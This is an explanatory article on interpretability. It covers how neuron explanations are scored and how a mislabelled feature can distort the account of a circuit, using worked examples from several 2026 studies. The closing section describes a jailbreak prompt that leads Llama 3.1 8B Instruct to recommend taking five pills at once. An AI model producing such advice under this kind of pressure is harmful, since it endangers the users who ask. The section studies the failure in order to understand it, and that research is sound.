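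Cammarata's main claim is that seemingly unrelated meanings usually grow out of one original meaning, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an image model, a neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars had long been the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

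An explainer may also report false second meanings because it can't read some of the text a feature responds to. In a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) inside web addresses, and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the web addresses, they also contained words with "pr". An explainer that couldn't decode them would have reported at least two unrelated meanings.

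Cammarata backs the claim with an audit of Qwen3-32B that he calls preliminary. In many newer models, a neuron's negative activations also carry information, so the audit treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. For GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 study, the Hindustan Times reported that he found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error on that figure is about four percentage points either way.

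Cammarata contrasts these figures with the 1.7% of neurons that the 2023 project found interpretable "by our most generous measure". That percentage almost certainly refers to a count in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post. GPT-4's explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons (1.7%). This corresponds to a simulation score, which is a correlation, above about 0.71.

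thezvi objects that going from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The 2023 figure counts neurons for which one short explanation predicted the activations closely enough, while the newer ones count neurons that someone judged to have one main job. A neuron can pass either test and fail the other:

- A neuron with only one meaning can fail the 2023 test if its firing strength varies so much that knowing where it fires accounts for less than half of the variance.
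- The feature in the constructed case, with 700 strong passages of kind A and 300 weak ones of kind B, could easily count as having one main meaning. The explanation "A" would still miss 30% of the passages on which it fires.

The 1.7% and 70% figures both concern GPT-2 XL, so the rise can't come from neurons having become cleaner. It must come from better explanations, a looser standard, or both. Running the 2023 test on new explanations of the same 500 neurons would help show how much each contributed. The step from 70% to 90% also involves a different model and a different unit. A neuron with one job for positive values and an unrelated one for negative values counts as two clean poles, although one explanation of the whole neuron would have to describe both.

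Cammarata acknowledges that his figures depend on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron that fires strongly on Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and people connected to him, and a Titanic neuron fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He counts these as related offshoots. Looking only at strong activations in small samples that he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97%, but that group can include neurons with several connected meanings.

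Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to this way of counting. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. The Hindustan Times reports a second objection, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that their understanding is complete. A neuron for pointed objects, for instance, might have an entirely different role when it fires with another neuron.

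Cammarata argues in the essay that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer more than the neuron. That may be right, but an accurate explanation still has to mention the neuron's related meanings. "Words containing 'iy'" has poor recall for a neuron that also fires on "do it yourself", even if the connection is natural.

The paper by Tigges and colleagues, which appeared in November 2026 as the technical companion to the essay, goes some way towards Nanda's position. It accepts that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what researchers count as one concept, and that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". It also provides stronger evidence than the audit, in the form of tests of the explanations:

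- A judge that read a neuron's description could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulating the neuron from its description restored 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off, but only for strong activations.
- Descriptions made it possible to write texts on which the neurons fired more strongly than on anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

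These results show that the descriptions capture the main meaning well, but they are much weaker evidence that the descriptions are complete. Random text contains few near misses. A simulation limited to strong activations leaves out the range where a weaker meaning would appear. A text that makes a feature fire extremely strongly confirms only the meaning its writer had in mind.

To defend the focus on strong firing, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 7.8% of neurons in each layer with the strongest activations on each token. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by just 2.9%. But a neuron that is firing weakly by its own standards can still be among the strongest on a particular token, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether weaker meanings matter. An average loss could also hide large effects on rare kinds of text. More relevantly, they found that neurons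 have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

The experiment covered a single model and excluded its shared expert, a group of neurons that is always active. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the experiment on 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, with the largest model at the lower end. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, the ordinary kind in which every neuron is available for every token. But the number of neurons needed per token rose with size, and was about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. So researchers can set aside much less of the weaker activity in these models than in the first one.

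Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's running total of activations. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons rarely combine concepts arbitrarily, but the result doesn't show how many kinds of text make a neuron fire. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when that neuron fires, produced with Transluce's method, doesn't mention "John". An explanation that named only the password tool would miss the Gospel, while "adds the name John" covers both.

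## How one wrong label changes the account of a circuit

Explanations also serve as labels in attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influenced which others while a model answered one prompt. Researchers use these labels to work out how the model reached its answer, so one wrong label can change their whole account.

### From graph to story

To build a graph, researchers run a model on a prompt and record which features fire. The features are often from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature helps to predict the output of its own feed-forward layer and of every later one. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Each arrow between two nodes has a weight, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, calculate as

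weight = source's activation × (change in target's activation ÷ change in source's activation)

The second factor is a gradient, computed with the model's nonlinear steps held fixed as they were on that prompt. If the source has an activation of 8 and each unit of that activation raises the target by 0.25, the weight is 8 × 0.25 = 2.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) report that an attribution graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B typically has between 600 and 5,000 features. Researchers drop the least influential features, label the rest, and merge those that seem to do the same job into supernodes, each with one shared label. They then read the arrows between supernodes as steps of reasoning. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that this work takes one to two hours per graph.

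The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which researchers at Anthropic studied in 2025. In the usual account, "Dallas" activates a "Texas" supernode, "capital" activates one that promotes the names of capitals, and together they lead to "Austin". The model seems to recall the state first and then its capital.

The formula for the arrows' weights doesn't include the labels. If someone renamed the "Texas" supernode "weather", every arrow would keep its weight, and the graph would account for just as much of the model's output as before. Measuring how complete a graph is therefore can't reveal a wrong label.

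If an account of a circuit depends on ten labels, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one explainer usually writes all the labels and may repeat the same mistake.

### A constructed case: a "Texas" feature that fires across the South

In this invented example, the Dallas graph contains a feature labeled "Texas" because the passages on which it fires most strongly are about Texas. It also fires nearly as strongly on Savannah, New Orleans and Nashville, and it promotes the capitals of southern states in general. For simplicity, the model has only three possible answers. The table shows how much each part of the graph adds to the score of each answer.

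| | Austin | Atlanta | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature, if it stood for Texas | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The feature as it really is | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Features for the word "Dallas" | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The arrow from the feature to "Austin" has a weight of 2.0 whichever label the feature has. With the label "Texas", the arrow looks like the second step of a two-step recall, and it adds more to Austin's score than the direct link from "Dallas" does. But the feature only narrows the answer to southern capitals. Austin leads Atlanta by 1.7, and 1.5 of that lead comes from the direct link. This leaves a much weaker account, in which the model recognises a southern place and has a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. The model may still identify the state using some other feature, but this graph is no longer evidence that it does.

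An obvious check is to switch the feature off, or double it, and see what happens to the answer. A model turns scores into probabilities by making each answer's probability proportional to e raised to its score, which gives these probabilities for "Austin":

| Feature's value | If it stood for Texas | As it really is |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 69% | 69% |
| Normal | 94% | 82% |
| Doubled | 99% | 87% |

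Switching the feature off makes "Austin" less likely and doubling it makes "Austin" more likely, whether or not the label is right. A researcher would see only one of the two columns and would probably think the result confirmed the label.

A better check is to run the prompt "The capital of the state containing Savannah is". A feature for Texas should not fire on it, but this one does. Prompts about Houston or Oakland wouldn't distinguish a feature for Texas from a feature for the South, because both would fire on Houston and neither would fire on Oakland.

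A feature swap can also expose the error. The researcher starts from the Oakland prompt, silences the features for Oakland and California, and sets the supposed Texas feature to the value it had on the Dallas prompt. If the label were right, Austin would lead Atlanta by 2.0, or odds of about 7 to 1. With the actual feature, the lead is 0.2, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. The researcher must leave out the "Dallas" features, since they would produce "Austin" even if the label were wrong.

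### Probe prompting: labels from extra prompts

Birardi and Paulo first released probe prompting in November 2025. The method labels features by fixed rules, using a few extra prompts that resemble the original. For the Dallas prompt, a language model wrote five such prompts, including "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

The software records which token each feature fires on most strongly in each prompt. A feature that fires most strongly on the same content word in at least 80% of the prompts is named after that word. A feature in the later layers that fires mainly on words such as "is" or "the" is named after the nearest content word it seems to be preparing for, as in "Say (Austin)". Two other rules cover features that fire on several related words and features that fire on much of the prompt. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

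These rules would probably miss the error in the constructed case, because Texas is the only southern state in the Dallas probes. A feature that fires across the South could be named "Texas" after its strongest token. Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that their probes are all variations on the original prompt, and they expect near-miss probes to discriminate much better.

They also argue that a label only has to be right for the kind of prompt under study, even if the feature means other things elsewhere. This is reasonable for a feature with an unrelated second meaning, such as one that fires on Texas and on cooking, because the second meaning plays no part in the Dallas prompt. The argument is less convincing for a feature that fires on places across the South. "Texas" would correctly describe what activated the feature, but it would make the information the feature passes to later layers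 seem more specific than it is.

On the Dallas graph, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. These supernodes carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for a published graph in which a person had grouped 21 features.

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by swapping features. They suppressed the supernodes for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's continuation contained the start of the second entity's answer. They repeated each swap with random features, matched for number and layer, and with the most influential features in the graph, matched for total influence.

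| Task | Swaps | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels carry information. Another test started from each of the 49 states other than Texas and tried to change the answer to Austin. The swaps worked for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and for 38 with the human ones. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the human supernodes, none of the swaps worked.

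But the 72.8% counts a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, after a search for the best strength. There were only three attempts with random features, though that can't explain a gap of 72 points. More importantly, some of the combinations include supernodes that promote the capital, and pushing those can produce the right answer even if the "Texas" label is wrong. Changing only the state supernode is the best test of the middle step. At a fixed strength, this worked in 24.1% of swaps, compared with 19.8% for the capital alone and 43.6% for both.

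The average also combines swaps between distant states with swaps between nearby ones. The nearby swaps matter most for detecting the error in the constructed case, because a feature that fires across the South would still help move the answer from Sacramento to Austin, but not from Atlanta to Austin.

Some failed swaps suggest wrong labels. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson" instead of naming Topeka. Birardi and Paulo concluded that the features in the "Kansas" supernode appear to represent cities in Kansas. In a swap from Windows to the virtual-reality headset maker Oculus, amplifying the "company" supernode led the model to "Rift", the product's name, and the founder's name never became likely. They think the "company" supernodes represent the product. If so, a graph that seems to run from product to company to founder has no separate company step.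 They describe such explanations of individual cases as hypotheses.

### Describing the features first and then grouping them

Patel and colleagues have a language model, GPT-5 mini, do all the work. For each feature in a Gemma 2 2B graph, it reads five passages on which the feature fires strongly and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, then writes a short description. It sorts the 50 most influential descriptions into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585.

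Because the grouping relies on the descriptions, a wrong description can also put a feature in the wrong supernode. One kind of mistake is more likely because the model is instructed to include a specific name in the label if it recurs in the passages, even in a minority of them. Suppose that 30% of a southern feature's strongest passages mention Texas. The chance that at least two of the five do is about 47%, which could be enough for the label "Texas". The model also sees the original prompt, but is instructed to use it only to settle ambiguities.

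The first check compared the automatic supernodes with human ones on 15 graphs. A judge read a description of a supernode and picked its member from ten feature descriptions. It was right 93.4% of the time for the automatic supernodes, 66.6% for the human ones and 22.1% for random groupings. But this test can't detect a wrong description. If GPT-5 mini describes a southern feature as "Texas" and puts it in a "Texas" supernode, the judge will still match the two. A second test used passages on which the features fire in place of descriptions, and the automatic supernodes barely beat the human ones, 83.2% to 81.8%.

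The second check used 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 cases, the graph had a supernode for the state or country. In two others, the relevant features were present but ungrouped, and in one there were none. Patel and colleagues found the supernodes by matching names, and a person removed false matches. The 97 is therefore a count of graphs with a supernode that had the expected label, and it doesn't measure whether the features inside fire only on that state or country.

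Setting these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, so they do affect the answer. But as in the constructed case, a feature that promotes several southern capitals would pass the same test.

One published label conflicts with the graph it comes from. The Dallas graph contains a feature labeled "capital (economics)", described as firing on the word "capital" in texts about finance and production. It must also have fired on the graph's prompt about capital cities, since it appears in the graph. The description fits the five passages but is too narrow. A reader who took it literally might think the model had considered money before answering "Austin". To account for this, the instructions for the final pass call for merging such features into a supernode like "capital (general)".

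Patel and colleagues also used the labels to search for unusual computations. They annotated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, reviewed ten by hand and found two worth reporting. In one, features related to rivers were active on the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which doesn't mention water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

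A search like this tends to pick out labelling errors, because a wrong label can make an ordinary computation look surprising. If every graph had ten labels, each right with probability 0.9, about 650 of the 1,000 graphs would contain at least one wrong label. Continuing the sentence, as Patel and colleagues did, helps guard against these errors because it provides evidence that doesn't depend on the labels.

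### Comparing labels with a known mechanism

Researchers can also test labels on tasks where they already know something about the computation. Earlier work found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact sum of the final digits and one for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems to see whether the labels would reveal these routes.

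Only 12 of the 1,885 supernode labels named a step in the arithmetic. 65% named something on the surface of the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% described the output of a number. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes still scored 87% on the test of picking the right feature from ten. The labels may well be true, but someone who had only these graphs would conclude that the model reads some digits and then writes a number.

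Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* looks at how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built the attribution graph and interpreted selected features by hand, without grouping them into supernodes.

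Goodfire doesn't report a mistaken label, but for many features the top-activating examples disagreed with the measured effect on the output:

- Feature 425104 fires most strongly just before the largest year in a passage, so "greater than" seems a natural label. But it promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. If the war began in 1790, it still promotes 1762.
- Feature 349410 affects the output only when the starting year is 1711, and then promotes years close to it. Its top-activating examples include many other numbers below 30.
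- Feature 402486 favours small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs, although it ranks 14th of 137 features by influence.

The measured effect of feature 425104 is closer to a fixed preference for late years than to a comparison between two years, but the label "greater than" would make the graph seem to contain a comparison. A fixed preference gives the right answer for a war that started in 1711 but can give the wrong one for a war that started in 1790. The prompt that Goodfire used to build the graph can't distinguish a comparison from a fixed preference, but testing about 100 starting years did.

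Goodfire says the reason for these disagreements is unclear. It suggests they may arise because the method measures each feature's effect alone, while the examples come from a model in which all the features interact. If so, the measured effects could be misleading too.

### Grouping by behaviour: ADAG

Arora and colleagues group neurons before describing them, so a poor description can't put a neuron in the wrong supernode. Their system, ADAG, works on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It records how much each prompt token contributed to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both, because ADAG takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities and counts any negative similarity as zero. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6. This tends to separate neurons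 that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions.

Language models then write separate descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and a simulator scores them by correlation, as in simulation scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the best ones into a short label. On eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand, the automatic input descriptions averaged 0.774 and a human expert's averaged 0.779. For outputs, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.812 and the expert's averaged 0.648. The automatic figures are for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

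Arora and colleagues also switched off each group and recorded the new answers. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7%, and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. This is good evidence that the label does not have the error in the constructed case. A group that responded only to southern places in general would raise the probability of Atlanta almost as much as that of Austin, so switching it off would barely change the odds between them.

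Arora and colleagues call the labels accurate, and this one seems to be. The longer descriptions of the same group are less precise. The input description refers to "mentions of specific locations including cities", with Dallas and Virginia Beach as examples, and the output description covers state capitals and cities in general. Some short labels also differ between tables. Group 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in another, and group 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other. These tables may come from separate runs of the summariser. If so, the account of a circuit can change between runs even though the neurons stay the same.

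### Labels in the analysis of a jailbreak

Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. The user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, says that five pills are left over from breakfast and claims to be in a rush. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups and labelled them. Arora and colleagues then set each group to zero or doubled it, generated 50 replies each time, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which were harmful. Without any change, 28% of the replies were harmful.

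| Label of the group | Harmful replies, group at zero | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits the results well. The model gave harmful advice three times as often without the "pills safety redirect" group. Separately, across about 150 rewordings of the prompt, harmful replies were less common when the group contributed more, with a correlation of −0.70.

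The other labels are less reliable. Arora and colleagues call the "urgent medication reminders" group "medical pronouns" elsewhere in the paper, and they think that here it makes the model follow instructions in general. If so, switching it off prevents harmful replies for a reason that neither label describes. "Medication safety deflection" could mean steering the conversation towards safety or away from it, so any result would appear to fit.

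The last label is the most misleading. Someone who wanted to make the model safer might reasonably switch off a group called "unsafe pill advice framing", but doing so doubled the share of harmful replies, from 28% to 56%. With 50 replies per setting, each figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The group may help the model to recognise unsafe requests, which would fit both the label's wording and the result.
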